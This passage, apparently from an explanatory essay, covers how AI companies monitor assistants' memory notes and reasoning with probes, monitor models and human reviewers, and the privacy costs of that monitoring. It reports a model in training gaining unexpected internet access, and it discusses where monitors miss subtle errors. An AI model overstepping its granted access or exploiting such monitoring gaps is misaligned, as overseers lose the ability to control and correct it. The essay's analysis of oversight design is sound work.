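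OpenAI monitors its models in several layers. The first uses probes, which look for patterns in a model's internal activity and so don't depend on what it writes. Other models then read its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can review the full record and call in a person. When a model in training gained unexpected internet access in September 2026, the system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

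Internet access is a clear event that can trigger an alarm. When a thinker writes "nuts" instead of "peanuts" in a note, there is no such event, so fast alerts would help mainly when the assistant acts on the notes. Probes might also help detect bad notes, but someone would first have to know which internal patterns accompany them.

A developer could make a background thinker easier to monitor by using a smaller model that reasons for longer. In earlier OpenAI research, such a model reportedly sometimes matched a stronger model with short reasoning and was easier to monitor, but it needed more computation. In a live chat, the longer reasoning would also delay the reply, but nobody waits for a background thinker. The stronger model that Letta recommends may give better notes but could make their origins harder to follow.

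The user is often the best judge of a note about herself. The woman knows at once that "nuts" is wrong, but a reviewer has to find Monday's log. A record she can open should therefore show each note with the words it came from and be more complete than ChatGPT's memory summary. Showing her the thinker's full reasoning would reveal more, but few people would read three hours of text a day, and some would be upset by the thinker's discarded guesses about them. She is also unlikely to recognise a sales tactic in a polite note about her guests.

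### The privacy cost of reading notes

Every extra reader of the notes learns about someone's private life. Some of the ChatGPT memories that Dash and colleagues studied included health details, and a thinker's notes can too. The notes also bring together facts that would otherwise be scattered across many conversations. The thinker's chain of thought can be even more intrusive, because it may contain guesses that never reached the notes, and remarks about people who never chose to use the assistant, such as the guest who can't eat shellfish.

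A company can limit how many of the notes people see by having a program read everything and showing reviewers only the cases it flags, although these may be the most sensitive ones. Removing names and addresses first has little downside. Removing health details would protect a user's privacy better, but reviewers could then no longer check whether a note about an allergy was right. A monitor from a different developer would share fewer blind spots with the assistant, but using it would mean sending the user's data to another company.

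Checking notes against logs also gives companies a reason to keep the logs longer. If the woman deletes Monday's conversation, nobody can later confirm that she said "peanuts" unless the company keeps a copy for its monitors, in which case her deletion hasn't removed much. A better rule would be to delete, or mark for review, any note whose only source was the deleted conversation. This would prevent notes from outlasting the evidence needed to correct them, though she might have to mention her allergy again.
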